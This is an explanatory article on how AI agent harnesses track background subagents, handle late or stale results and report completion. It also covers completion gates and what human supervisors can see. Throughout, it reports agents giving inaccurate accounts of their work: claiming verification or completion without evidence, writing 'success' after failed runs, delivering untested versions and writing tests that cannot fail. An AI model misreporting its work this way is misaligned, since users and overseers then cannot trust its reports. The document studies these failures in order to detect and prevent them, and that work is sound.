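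Independent subagents are also easier to lose. A long conversation eventually fills the parent's context window, and the harness replaces older messages with a summary. If task identifiers existed only in those messages, the summary could omit them, leaving the parent with no record of the subagents it had started. Those subagents would be orphaned even though nothing had crashed. LangChain keeps the identifiers in a separate record that summarising doesn't affect. It also labels each subagent's conversation with the parent's identifier, so a developer can search for subagents whose parent no longer exists.

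LangChain lists a known problem in which a parent agent sometimes starts a background task and then checks it in a loop, which blocks the conversation just as a foreground subagent would. The suggested fix is to instruct the parent to return control to the user after every launch, which by design makes the parent more likely to give its final response before the background work has finished.

### What each design costs

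The table applies the designs to the upgrade and assumes that the parent behaves as the design intends.

| Design | Waiting time | Steering | Certainty that work has stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured concurrency | The user gets no reply before minute 14. | The parent can't redirect subagents while it waits, though cancelling the block stops them all. | Leaving the block guarantees that every task started in it has ended. |
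| Hermes Agent, interactive session | The parent can reply at once, while nested subagents wait for their own workers. | The parent can redirect or stop a subagent at its next step. | A subagent's end also ends the processes it owns, apart from any it hands over. After a crash, the status is "unknown". |
| LangChain's asynchronous subagents | The parent can reply at once. | The parent can send new instructions or cancel, by default interrupting the current run. | The parent or application has to check the task list, because some subagents can't wake an idle parent. |

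A harness can get a reliable signal without keeping the parent silent. Dijkstra and Scholten's algorithm lets an agent go idle, answer messages and start work again before it sends its last acknowledgement. A harness that kept such counts could let the parent talk to the user from minute 7 and still show the task as open until minute 15. The user could redirect C at any time. However, the harness must record every agent, command and message. If one goes missing, it must keep the task open until a timeout expires or a person gives up on the missing item.

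## What happens when a subagent's result arrives late

A harness with complete records can show when all work on the payment-library upgrade has stopped, but it can't tell the parent agent what C's report means for the answer the user already has. Depending on what C found and did, the report could affect that answer in four ways:

- It confirms the answer if C found no remaining calls to the old library and changed nothing.
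- It extends the answer if C adds something useful, such as a warning about a setting that will soon stop working, and the rest stays true.
- It contradicts the answer if C reports that the billing code still needs the old library.
- It invalidates the answer if C's work has removed the grounds for it, even though nothing in the report disagrees with it.

Invalidation is the hardest to notice, and it happens in the example. C's edits to nine files made T's accurate test report stale, meaning it no longer describes the current code. The parent gets no message about this, because T ended at minute 6 and C, which was assigned only the cleanup, reports only on that. C had been running since minute 0, so it may also have changed files during the test run. If it did, the 240 tests didn't all run on the same version of the code.

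*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) describes a small computer-network test of whether checkers detect stale evidence. The researchers replayed evidence from three successful tasks, three times each, after a network fault had made it out of date. A checker that judged only the content of the evidence accepted it all nine times, while one that also checked its origin and age rejected it every time.

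*Knowing When to Stop* (2026) applies a similar rule to coding agents. It counts an agent's claim to have verified its work as unsupported unless the agent ran a relevant check after its last change to the source code. In two set-ups of 510 runs each, 22 runs (4%) and 32 runs (6%) ended with an unsupported claim. An AI assistant judged the records, so the figures are approximate.

### How Async-RBench tests late results

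Async-RBench, which Zeng and colleagues published in October 2026, is the most detailed test of how parent agents handle such results. It has 200 tasks, 40 from each of five existing benchmarks. In each task, a parent agent delegates work to subagents with separate workspaces and keeps working while they run. The benchmark scores how the parent responds to one particular result, called the target. An earlier benchmark, *ClawArena-Team* (2026), adds or replaces files between rounds so that the right answers change, but it doesn't score the response to each subagent's result separately.

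The tasks cover eight scenarios, with 25 in each. The last column of the table gives the average score out of 100 across the nine agents in the study.

| Scenario | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed authority | An invoice's details arrive after the parent has checked the summary table. | 29.1 |
| Staleness and ordering | An old offer arrives after the parent has saved a newer agreement for $42. | 40.2 |
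| Conflicting results | Evidence of a duplicate index arrives after the parent has ranked the causes of slow database writes. | 31.2 |
| Duplication and replay | A completion message arrives again after the parent has integrated the work. | 8.6 |
| Partial to complete | Columns from two spreadsheets arrive before the complete merged table. | 21.3 |
| Subagent failure | A delivery subagent declines its part of an order. | 12.2 |
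| Scope and dependencies | An audio file for a whole slideshow arrives after the parent has planned to add it to one slide. | 57.5 |
| Resource stragglers | A key diagnosis is late, and fewer subagents can now run at once. | 60.7 |

The $42 agreement shows that the last result to arrive can be the oldest. Conflicting results can also both be right. In one task, the parent had to remove a password or similar secret from a code repository. Scans of the current files and the reachable history found nothing, but a scan of the repository's stored objects found the secret in an object that was no longer reachable from the history. The parent had to compare what each scan had covered, because accepting the newer report or the result most scans agreed on could have left the secret in place.

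If each result arrived as soon as its subagent finished, the same result could come before a decision in one run and after it in another. Zeng and colleagues therefore use a controller that holds each finished result until the parent has reached a set point, such as receiving another result or creating a certain file. The controller adds results to the parent's input one at a time, without any information about what they affect, and by default lets the parent respond up to four times before it releases the next result. If the parent doesn't reach the set point within a time limit, the controller releases the result anyway.

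For each target, the researchers wrote a contract that the agents can't see. It lists the changes the parent must make or avoid, the valid work it must preserve, the checks it must run and the outcome it must reach. A contract for C's report might require the parent to rerun the tests and repair any failures, keep the migrated code and avoid restarting the migration. The final code would have to pass the tests.

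Each part of the contract gets a score from 0 to 1. The process score P is the average for changes, preserved work, prohibited changes and checks, leaving out any part that doesn't apply. The outcome score Q measures the final state. For a run with n targets, the Dynamic Replanning Score is

DRS = (100/n) × Σ (Pᵢ + Qᵢ)/2.

Every task has one target, so n is 1. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra was writing a research proposal on image generation when a late result added requirements for speed and memory use. Terra included the new requirements (1) and kept the original goals (1), but never properly checked the revised proposal (0). The contract prohibited nothing, so P was (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 2/3. The final proposal met the requirements, so Q was 1 and the score was 100 × (2/3 + 1)/2, or about 83.3. A score based only on the outcome would not have reflected the lack of a proper check.

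### What the agents did with late results

The nine agents scored between 19.2 (Gemini 3 Flash High) and 45.1 (Claude Sonnet 5). Programs that Zeng and colleagues wrote to handle each result correctly scored 96.4 to 98.8, so high scores were possible. The researchers also replayed three of the models without showing them the target result. Those runs scored 3.7 to 16.1, so an agent can earn some credit by carrying on as if nothing had arrived.

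The lowest averages were 8.6 for duplicate reports and 12.2 for subagent failures. The parent has no new work to do after a duplicate, and after a failure it needs to repair only the affected part. In one run, a subagent working on a food-delivery app invented its own orders and delivery zones. The parent rejected that result, kept the work of three other subagents and wrote the missing part itself.

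However, a parent that ends its run before the target arrives scores zero, even if it had already finished the job properly and lost nothing by missing a second copy of a message. The average of 8.6 for duplicates therefore doesn't show how often agents mishandled the duplicates they received.

Unreliable checking was the most common problem in 106 runs the researchers examined. One parent's test for a security fix printed "FAIL" if the fix didn't work but didn't signal an error, so the test could never fail. Rerunning such a test after a late edit wouldn't show whether the fix still worked.

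Zeng and colleagues also told three of the models to rebuild their remaining plan after every result. This raised the models' scores by only 2.6 to 3.5 points and required 7.5% to 10.2% more model calls. The researchers don't report whether the agents followed the instruction, so the gain may have been small because agents ignored it or because their new plans repeated old mistakes. In the payment-library upgrade, a new plan would help only if the parent noticed that T's result was out of date.

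### Does waiting for every result help?

Zeng and colleagues ran the same tasks with batched delivery, in which the parent received all the results at once after every subagent had ended. Average task success was 29.7% with batched delivery and 26.0% with asynchronous delivery. All nine agents did worse with asynchronous delivery, by 1.0 to 6.0 percentage points, and eight used more tokens. Samway and colleagues similarly found that teams did worse when their lead kept working while the others ran.

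A parent agent that continues before a subagent delivers its result can lose that work. In one pair of runs, an agent using Qwen3.5 27B had to produce two sets of plans for a scheduling task. With asynchronous delivery, the parent received a validation report while a subagent still held the second set in its own workspace. The parent gave its final answer, and the shutdown cancelled the subagent before it could deliver the plans, so the final checks found them missing. With batched delivery, the parent received both sets and passed.

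Async-RBench ends a run when the parent agent declares that it has finished, so a late result can't start another turn. Claude Code would normally have waited for the subagent, up to its time limit, and the parent could then have corrected its answer. The benchmark is therefore harsher than some products here.

The comparison doesn't show that asynchronous delivery caused the lower success rate. Subagents ran separately in each mode and could produce different results, and the delivery rules differed in more than timing. In another task, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 opened a damaged database before any report arrived and filled in its records by guesswork. With batched delivery, both decoded the database's log first. But the subagents' reports didn't contain the full answer in either mode, so the difference came from whether the parent agent examined the original evidence.

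The benchmark controls when late results arrive, and this timing may differ from real use. It also doesn't score cases where several late results affect one another. Stronger models have come out since the ones tested, so current agents may score higher.

### Why rerunning the old tests may not be enough

In a newer study, *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, Lyu, Yin and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-6.1 Sol, Opus 5.5 and other models. They examined how edits by a parent and its subagents broke working code, but didn't control when results arrived. In long runs on three hard tasks, the agents often changed code that every input passed through, usually by adding an error check, which rejected valid inputs belonging to other features.

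Lyu, Yin and Zhang attributed 15 such breaks to multi-agent runs. In 14 of them, the agent ran its own test cases after the edit, but none used an input that the new code rejected. For example, a parent using GPT-5.6 Sol was rebuilding a compiler and added a check that rejected any string followed by a line break. Every import line in the language contains such a string, so the check rejected them all. The parent then ran 27 tests, all on one-line programs, and found nothing wrong.

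Single agents made this kind of mistake too, so late results aren't its only cause. But the multi-agent runs broke working code more often and more severely. In the payment-library upgrade, if C had also broken something that the 240 existing tests didn't cover, the parent would have needed new tests for C's edits.

### When agents share the same files

Async-RBench gives every subagent a separate workspace, but Claude Code's subagents share one by default, so an agent's information can become out of date while it works. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of an agent that reads a file of shared functions and then spends a few minutes writing code that calls one of them, while another agent renames that function. Both agents do their jobs correctly, but the new code calls a function that no longer exists.

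In a stale read, an agent acts on information that has changed since the agent read it. In a lost update, two agents read the same version of a file and edit different parts, and the second to save overwrites the first one's work. Neither problem is new, but Yang and colleagues point out that a model can take seconds or minutes to generate its next action, while many tools take milliseconds. This leaves much more time for another agent to change something.

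Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, defines five such problems, known as concurrency anomalies:

- Stale generation: an agent reads a value at time r, another agent writes a different value at time w, and the first commits its own work at time c, where r < w < c. For example, an agent books a flight for 14 June after the user has changed the date to the 21st.
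- Phantom tool: an agent plans to use a tool that disappears before the call.
- Causal cascade: an agent's work survives after the system has withdrawn an earlier result on which it depended.
- Tool-effect reordering: the effects of several tool calls happen in a different order from the one the agent intended.
- Split view: two agents read different values for the same item from different copies of the data.

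Khan used simulated tools to show that actions can take effect out of order in LangGraph, a framework for building agents. A model requested five steps in the right order, from creating a database to sending live traffic to it. LangGraph ran the calls at the same time, so the faster ones took effect first. In all 18 turns in which GPT-4o mini requested the full sequence at once, live traffic was enabled before the database existed. The conversation record still listed the results in the intended order, so a parent agent or user reading it would have seen nothing wrong.

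How often stale generation happens depends heavily on the design. In three workloads Khan built to range from low to high risk, it occurred in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions with GPT-4o. In six other scenarios based on public examples, it occurred in 90 of 100 sessions with a shared workspace and in none of the 500 without one.

A stale value doesn't always affect the result. Khan gave agents the current value instead and checked whether they made a different decision. Reviewers changed their decision in all 43 cases, engineers in 18 of 33 and editors in none of 100. In all these cases, the agent had originally read a field that nobody had filled in yet. Stale information is most concerning for a subagent that tests or reviews other agents' work, as T does.

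Yang and colleagues trace the coordination failures in Cemri and colleagues' dataset, about 37% of all failures, to problems such as stale reads. Khan's detector found no stale generation in the 600 records it could read, about half of those available, but few of the 600 involved agents reading and changing shared data. The 37% figure is therefore poor evidence of how common stale reads are.

### Controls on shared work

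Giving each agent its own copy of the files stops agents from overwriting one another's work. Yang and colleagues cite a coding system that scored 63.3% with separate copies and 55.5% without them, compared with 57.2% for a single agent. The agents still have to merge their copies, and an automatic merge detects edits to the same lines but not a call to a function that another agent has renamed. Some things, such as a live server, can't practically be copied.

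Databases commonly use two other controls. With locking, an agent reserves what it reads or writes, and others wait. With abort-and-retry, agents work freely, but one must start again if something it read has changed by the time it commits. In Khan's three workloads, locking eliminated stale generation, while a form of abort-and-retry left it in 3% of sessions in one workload because it didn't check agents that only read. Compared with no control, locking cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Abort-and-retry added about 8% to token use in one workload, but each abort added roughly one repeated generation.

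Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoAgent* that both controls were too slow for agents in frequent conflict. In their main example, one agent lists the services running a faulty version of some software so that it can repair them. Before the repair, a second agent copies one of these services to create a trial version that will later receive a small share of live traffic. The copy is faulty too, but the first agent misses it because it isn't on the list. Both agents report success, and nothing looks wrong until traffic reaches the copy. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would have avoided the problem.

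CoAgent, their alternative, works as follows:

1. It ranks the agents at the start and records what each tool call reads and writes.
2. If a higher-ranked agent changes something that a lower-ranked agent has read, CoAgent notifies the lower-ranked one.
3. The notified agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the work that depended on it.
4. If writes take effect in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes them and applies them again in order, using an undo step that each tool prepared in advance.
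5. Actions that nobody can undo, such as payments, wait until every higher-ranked agent has committed its work.

Notifications go in only one direction because agents could otherwise keep undoing each other's work. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y and another must set y to half of x. If each recalculated whenever the other changed its value, neither would ever finish.

| Method | Average speed across ten workloads (one agent at a time = 1) | Time in the main example | Trial copy correct? |
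|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 1 | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | No |
| Locking | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Abort-and-retry | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| CoAgent | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Across the ten workloads, agents without coordination reached a correct result in only 13% of trials. They should fail much less often in ordinary work, because Lyu, Zhang and colleagues designed each workload to make its two agents conflict. CoAgent came within about 5% of the accuracy of running one agent at a time and used 15% more tokens. In 5 of 100 trials, an agent received a notification but misjudged whether it mattered.

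CoAgent treats a result as correct if agents working at the same time could also have got it by working one after another. This standard applies to independent agents rather than to a parent and its subagents, and it wouldn't necessarily prevent the mistake in the payment-library upgrade. If T had run first and C afterwards, T would still have reported passing tests and C would still have broken two of them. To prevent this, CoAgent would have to rank C above T, so that C's edits triggered a notification and T ran the tests again, which requires someone to know that the final tests depend on the cleanup.

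Another approach makes agents declare their edits before they start. *Claim Plane* (Nikolaev, 2026) tested this on 30 pairs of coding tasks, with three runs of each. The share of runs in which both features worked together rose from 23.3% to 50.0%. But the system made the agents take turns in 96.7% of runs, and always taking turns also gave 50.0%. A more selective version allowed more parallel work, but only 22.2% of its runs succeeded. It stopped 46 of 90 runs because an agent tried an edit it hadn't declared. In 45 of those 46, the agent had declared the right file but not the right part of it.

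Agents can also share information about their work without such strict limits. *AgentRoom* (2026) attributes its gains to letting agents claim files, announce progress and check what others are doing. Without coordination, several agents did worse than one. Automatic merging alone gave them identical text but didn't make their intentions agree. Sarkar (2026), in *Before the Pull Request*, reports that a similar shared log cut the share of work that repeated a teammate's task from 78% to 0%. In the payment-library upgrade, C's claims on any files it hadn't finished editing would still have been open at minute 7, giving the parent a specific reason not to treat T's test result as final.

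## How to report status so that people can rely on it

The user learned little from the message "The upgrade is done and all tests pass" because a parent agent could send it whether or not the upgrade was finished. A reliable report contains facts that would differ depending on whether the work was finished, and enough of them for the user to decide what to do next.

### What a report must contain

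| Content | The upgrade at minute 7 | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Each delegated part and its state | T has ended, and C and C1 are running. | The user takes the end of one part for the end of the task. |
| The source and time of each state | The harness's list at minute 7 | The user can't tell a record from a guess, or a current state from an old one. |
| The version that each check covered | 240 tests passed on files that C could still edit. | An old pass seems to cover new code. |
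| Running work that may change the answer | C is still removing calls to the old library. | The user relies on a provisional answer. |
| What failed | Nothing so far | A missing result looks like good news. |
| What the user should not do yet | Merge or deploy the code | The user has to work out the consequences alone. |

Each version of the files needs a name that changes whenever the files do. A harness can compute this name, called a fingerprint or hash, from the files' contents, so that changing a single character gives a different fingerprint. It should compute the fingerprint before and after each test run. If the two differ, the files changed during the run, and the test result doesn't describe any single version.

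Agents sometimes report checks that they ran on a different version from the one they delivered. In *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its program for repairing code repositories worked on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run.

"What failed" should include work that a subagent only partly finished. Otherwise, the parent can summarize a partial result as a success. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (Nguyen and Tran, 2026) describes a system that forbids this. If a worker reports "partial" or "not_fixed", the coordinating agent can't report the work as complete.

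### Recorded facts and the model's account

A report should label recorded facts and judgments differently. The harness can record when it started each agent, which commands ran, their exit codes and the fingerprint of the files, and a program should put these facts in the report without going through the model. The harness can't judge why a test failed, whether C's edits matter to the answer or whether the code does what the user wanted.

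"240 of 240 tests passed" is a recorded fact if it comes from the test command's output, but a model's account if it comes from T's summary. Putting the account in a structured field doesn't make it a recorded fact. For example, the AppWorld agents that Advani examined wrote "success" in a database field after most of their failed runs.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) compared what agents told real developers with the records of the work. In one case, an agent added calls to a routine that was supposed to create missing database tables, and told the user that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the routine discarded every instruction it was given. The record showed that the agent had added the calls, but not that they worked.

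Yang, He and colleagues also built a detector that uses GPT-6 Astra to compare each claim with the record. On 419 reports, it scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a measure that gives equal weight to the faithful and unfaithful classes. The same model scored about 13 points lower when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims. A detector like this could check the model's part of a status report, but it can't check claims about work missing from the record.

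Facts and conclusions need separate checks. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 labels agents delivered were correct, but sixteen responses misreported facts and eleven others exceeded their authorised scope. In another experiment, agents could report the facts correctly without giving the requested verdict.

### Three vocabularies for task states

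A program that compiles a status report needs a state for each part, and existing systems offer different sets of states.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardises how one agent delegates work to another, including agents built by different companies. Version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, according to Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026). Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists nine task states. An active task is submitted or working, an interrupted task requires input or authentication, and a task that has ended is completed, failed, canceled or rejected. The ninth state, unspecified, covers anything unknown. Each status can include a message and the time it was recorded.

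A2A usefully separates an agent that declined a task from one that tried and failed. But its "working" status covers both an agent that is editing files and one that is waiting for its own subagents. The protocol doesn't expose a remote agent's internal plan or tools, so if C were remote, C1 might never be visible to the parent.

A2A defines "completed" as finished successfully, but the agent that did the work reports that status. According to *Life of a Task*, a guide to the protocol, a task that has ended can't restart, and any follow-up becomes a new task. This avoids the confusion that resumed subagents cause in Claude Code, but it also means T's task would stay "completed" after C's edits had made its result stale. The guide deliberately makes the client, the side that requested the work, responsible for tracking versions and judging whether a result is acceptable.

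The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how agents use outside tools. MCP's *Tasks* lists five states for long-running tool calls: working, input_required, completed, failed and cancelled. "Failed" covers only errors in the protocol's request format, JSON-RPC. Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, explains that a tool result marked as an error still counts as completed. If T ran the tests through such a tool and the tool marked two failing tests as an error, the task's state would be "completed".

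According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, "failed" did include such results in the earlier version. After an upgrade, a program written for that version could therefore mistake a failed test run for a success unless it also read the result.

Cancellation is uncertain too, because the server has to acknowledge a request to cancel but doesn't have to stop the work. The current version also removed the method for listing tasks, as Vaswani notes, so a client that loses a task's identifier can't find it that way. The harness therefore has to keep its own record of delegated work.

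The status display in OpenClaw, an open-source agent harness, separates subagents that are running or queued from those waiting for approval, input, other agents' messages, outside work or their own subagents. It also has a state for a subagent that has finished running but whose result the harness hasn't finished delivering. If the display can't observe any activity, it reports the activity as unavailable, which doesn't mean the task failed.

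When a subagent succeeds, OpenClaw gives the parent the status "completed; ready for parent review" and tells it to verify the result before deciding whether the original task is done. This wording makes clear that the user's request isn't necessarily complete when a subagent finishes. But OpenClaw counts delivery as successful once the parent has received the result, whatever the parent does with it.

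The table applies the three vocabularies to the payment-library upgrade.

| Situation | A2A | MCP | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| C is waiting for C1. | working | working | waiting for children |
| C needs the user's approval. | input required | input_required | waiting for approval |
| C has ended, but the parent hasn't received its report. | completed | completed | finished, with settlement pending |
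| The parent has the report but hasn't acted on it. | completed | completed | completed; ready for parent review |
| The parent has integrated the report. | no separate state | no separate state | no separate state |
| Later edits have made T's result stale. | no separate state | no separate state | no separate state |
| The user has accepted the work. | no separate state | no separate state | no separate state |

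A harness should keep separate fields for whether an agent is running, how its run ended, whether the parent has received and integrated the result, and which version the result describes. Adding more states to a single list wouldn't work as well, because several can apply at once. At minute 15, for example, T has ended, the parent has read its report, and its result is stale. A2A tasks have a free-form metadata field that could hold this information, but another company's software wouldn't be programmed to look for it.

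### The two messages, rewritten

With these fields available, an accurate report at minute 7 could be:

> The task is still running, so the code isn't ready to merge or deploy.
>
> - Running at minute 7 (harness): cleanup agent C and its subagent, C1.
> - Tests (harness): 240 of 240 passed at minute 6, on files that C could still edit.
> - Failures (harness): none so far.
> - Effect on the answer (parent's judgment): the cleanup is removing the remaining calls to the old library and may break code that passed.
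> - Next (parent's plan): a full test run once the cleanup ends. You can start reading the new code now.

The harness supplies the line about C1, which the parent may not know about.

At minute 15, the parent had read C's report but hadn't rerun the tests:

> No tests have run on the current files, so they aren't ready to merge or deploy. The harness records that nothing except this reply was running at minute 15, that all 240 tests passed in the last run at minute 6, and that the last edit came after that run. It also records that the cleanup changed nine files in total. There are no known failures. The parent plans to do a full test run next.

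The original message, "Cleanup is finished too", was true but omitted the order of events. If the message lists the last test run next to the last edit, the user can see that no tests have run since that edit, without knowing anything about subagents. It would be even better for the parent agent to run the tests before replying, and a harness can require that.

### A gate for completion

A completion gate is a program that decides whether the harness may mark a task as complete. In pseudocode:

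```
function check_completion(task):
    open = running agents (except the parent) + running commands
           + undelivered messages - declared items
    if open is not empty: return NOT_YET(open)
    if any result lacks a recorded decision: return NOT_YET(those results)
    v = fingerprint(files)
    for each required check:
        if it has not passed on v: run it on a copy of v
        if it fails: return NOT_YET(the failure)
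    if fingerprint(files) != v or new work has started:
        return NOT_YET("changed during the checks")
    return READY_FOR_ACCEPTANCE(v)
```

The harness calls the function when the parent is about to end a turn, so the list of running agents doesn't include the parent. The declared items are meant to continue after the task ends, such as a development server. For each subagent's result, the parent must record whether it made changes in response, decided none were needed, or rejected the result. The harness can confirm that the parent recorded a decision, but not that the decision was right.

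At minute 7, the gate returns NOT_YET and lists C and C1. At minute 15, nothing else is running, so the gate runs the tests on the final files and returns the two failures to the parent. Even if the parent carelessly records that C's report needs no further work, the tests still expose the failures. When every check passes, the gate returns "ready for acceptance", because the user decides whether to accept the work.

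*StructAgent* (2026) uses a similar gate for agents that operate desktop applications. In one task, an agent had to fill in the host cities of 21 conferences in a spreadsheet. The agent claimed to be done after filling in 8, but the gate kept the task open until all 21 were present. The comparison system, which had no gate, left many cells blank and ran out of steps.

That is a single case, and broader evidence is scarce. Nguyen and Tran describe a working system in which agents propose completion and a read-only verifier decides, but only 17 of its roughly 1,800 verification events came from real use, and they don't claim that the gate improved the work. The retail verifier in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* rejected most wrong outcomes but barely raised the share of tasks that agents got right, so a gate mainly makes the completion label more trustworthy.

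### How the gate can fail

If a harness delivers reports only between turns, a gate that keeps the parent's turn open until C reports could block forever. NOT_YET should therefore let the parent end its turn but not label the task "complete". The task then stays open while the parent talks to the user.

Retries need a limit because some tests can never pass, and a task that reaches the limit should stay open rather than be marked complete. *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) includes a test case about approving a new supplier, in which one of six obligations lacks the evidence its contract requires. The system should ask for more work and keep that obligation on the list. If the agent keeps submitting invalid evidence, the system should escalate the case after a set number of attempts.

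Overly strict checks also cause blocking. Nguyen and Tran ran a second, purely advisory checker alongside their verifier. It predicted 518 blocks, and only 2 of those predictions were right. Teams should trial a new check this way before letting it block real work.

The first line of the gate misses unregistered work, such as a program that the harness doesn't track. The last fingerprint comparison catches an edit made during the checks but not one made afterward, so the gate approves version v rather than whatever is in the folder, and the user should merge exactly that version. This protects only files, and an unregistered program could still change a live database after the gate has approved the code.

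Weak tests let bad work through even if the record is perfect. The 240 tests might all pass while calls to the old library remain, so the required checks for this upgrade should include a search for those calls. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) instructs an AI judge to match every requirement with something it can observe, and not to treat passing tests as proof of completion, because the tests may miss the required behaviour or have been weakened. A gate should therefore use test files that the agents can't edit, or at least show the user any changes to them.

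A checklist doesn't help if the agent ticks off items without verifying them. In a case from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked for an item-by-item check of a feature, and the agent replied that all 10 tasks were in place. The feature then failed because the database lacked a column it needed.

An agent can also edit the record, perhaps without meaning to deceive. If the list of open work is a file in the repository, a subagent told to tidy up might delete it. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* shows how to stop Claude's editing tools from changing protected files, but warns that Claude can still change them with shell commands. The harness should keep the record where the agents have no permission to write, for instance by sending each event to a separate server.

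The gate needs the same protection. A project's settings file can turn off a user's hooks in Claude Code, so an organisation should install the gate in its centrally managed settings. It should also make sure that the task stays open if the gate breaks, because by default Claude Code usually lets an action continue when a hook's server doesn't respond.

### Unread reports and the cost of checking

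Few users want to read five lines of status every time a subagent finishes. The report can lead with a single state and keep the rest a click away. The parent should use the first of these that applies:

1. Needs you: a question or permission request is waiting, or something has failed that the parent can't fix.
2. Still working: delegated work is running, or its result is undelivered or not integrated.
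3. Not checked: work has stopped, but the required checks haven't passed on the current version.
4. Ready for acceptance: the gate has approved a named version.

This order puts the state that most restricts the user first, so that a reader who stops after one line doesn't merge too early. Any warning against merging or deploying belongs in the first line too. "Needs you" should be rare, or users will learn to ignore it. In OpenClaw, a parent should report a goal as blocked only when continuing requires new authority from the user or an outside decision that isn't available. The parent should fix ordinary problems itself.

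Claims of completion need more supporting detail than admissions of unfinished work. In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, and all nine claimed completion. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial work or failure were contradicted. These are small numbers from one benchmark, but they suggest that agents should attach evidence when they report "Ready for acceptance" and can usually report "Still working" without it.

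The objection that the gate takes too long is stronger. T's test run took up to six minutes, and the gate could add that much to every attempt to finish. But Yang, He and colleagues found that when a user challenged a false or unsupported claim and the agent admitted it, dealing with the claim took an average of 4.3 more user turns and 12.71 minutes of agent and tool time. Counting only machine time, a six-minute test run would have to prevent such an episode about 47% of the time to save as much time as it takes. Test runs probably wouldn't prevent them that often, since 37.24% of the reports the researchers sampled contained an unfaithful claim and tests would catch only some of those.

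However, the 12.71 minutes exclude the user's own time between messages and any damage from code that someone merged in the meantime. Both depend on the task, so the amount of checking should too. Nguyen and Tran use light checks for narrow, well-defined jobs and reserve the full procedure for risky or ambiguous ones. The gate can also skip any check that has already passed on the same fingerprint. A user who wants a quick explanation of some code doesn't need a gate, but six minutes of checking is worthwhile before merging a change to how a company takes payments.

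## What people supervising background agents can and cannot catch

After the message at minute 7, the user supervising the payment-library upgrade still has to notice that C and C1 are running, judge whether their work could change the result, answer their requests, and stop them if something goes wrong. Noticing them matters most, because a user who believes a subagent has ended won't answer its requests or stop it.

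A premature "done" makes the user less likely to notice what a subagent is still doing. The user turns to something else, and for the next seven minutes subagent C can edit files with nobody watching. A subagent with other tools could pay for a service or email a customer. According to Anthropic, a subagent's requests count towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, so even ordinary work uses up the user's allowance.

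Many users have learned to distrust an agent's claim that a task is finished. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said that agents often claimed completion while parts were missing or broken (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). But a user who doubts the quality of finished work may still not suspect that agents are still running.

### What Claude Code's agent view shows

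Agent view shows each background session in one row, with its name, an icon for its state, a one-line summary and its age. Anthropic defines six possible states.

| State | Anthropic's meaning | What the user still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Working | Claude is running tools or generating a response. | Whether the work is getting anywhere |
| Needs input | Claude is waiting for something only the user can provide. | What else is running in the meantime |
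| Idle | The session has nothing to do. | Whether the last request succeeded |
| Completed | The task finished successfully. | Whether the result meets the request |
| Failed | The task ended with an error. | What changed before the error |
| Stopped | The user stopped the session, or its process ended from outside. | Which edits it had already made |

Subagents have no rows of their own, so a supervisor would see only the parent's row, and none for T, C or C1. Anthropic counts a session with a running subagent as working when deciding whether to keep its process alive. If the row follows the same rule, it would show "Working" at minute 7. That would be correct, but the row would look the same if the parent were still drafting its reply. A script that reads the session's state gets "done" once the session has finished its turn and is waiting for the next instruction. At minute 15, the script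 would therefore get "done" even though the code fails two tests.

The summary has a similar weakness. While a session is working, its text comes from the session's own recent output. A small, cheap model rewrites the summary at the end of each turn, and every few minutes during a long turn. If the model relies on the parent's closing message, it will repeat the parent's mistake.

The default layout puts finished, failed and stopped sessions together in a group called "Completed". Their icons differ in colour, but sessions that don't fit on the screen collapse into a line that shows only how many there are. A user could miss a failed session there, although Claude Code sends a notification when a session fails while agent view is open.

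The user has to open the session, which Anthropic calls attaching, to see the subagents. A panel there shows nested subagents as a tree, so at minute 7 it would list C with a mark for one descendant. According to Anthropic, a subagent's row disappears immediately if the subagent succeeds, and after 30 seconds if it fails or the user stops it. A user who looks a minute after the subagent ends can't tell from the panel whether it succeeded, failed or was stopped.

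### Answering requests and stopping work

Suppose subagent C needs permission to delete the old library's configuration. When the prompt appears in the parent's session, the user can press Esc to deny the deletion without stopping C.

In agent view, the session moves to "Needs input". The user can answer an ordinary question from the list, but must attach to the session to answer a permission prompt. If they type a reply to the prompt from the list, it joins the queue and C stays blocked. An earlier version of Anthropic's guide said a typed reply would answer the prompt, so a user who learned the old behaviour might think they had answered it.

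A user's answer to a permission prompt can also cover more than they intended. A choice that lasts beyond one action applies to the whole session, including the main conversation. If the user allows C to delete files for the rest of the session, T and the parent can delete files too. The prompt names only C, so the user could easily assume that the permission applies only to C. Approving one action at a time is safer for anything risky.

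Many developers don't look closely at these prompts. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. 36% did so for using the internet or outside tools, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files. Developers who reviewed code carefully were not significantly more careful about actions. Among them, 61% often approved at least one type without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

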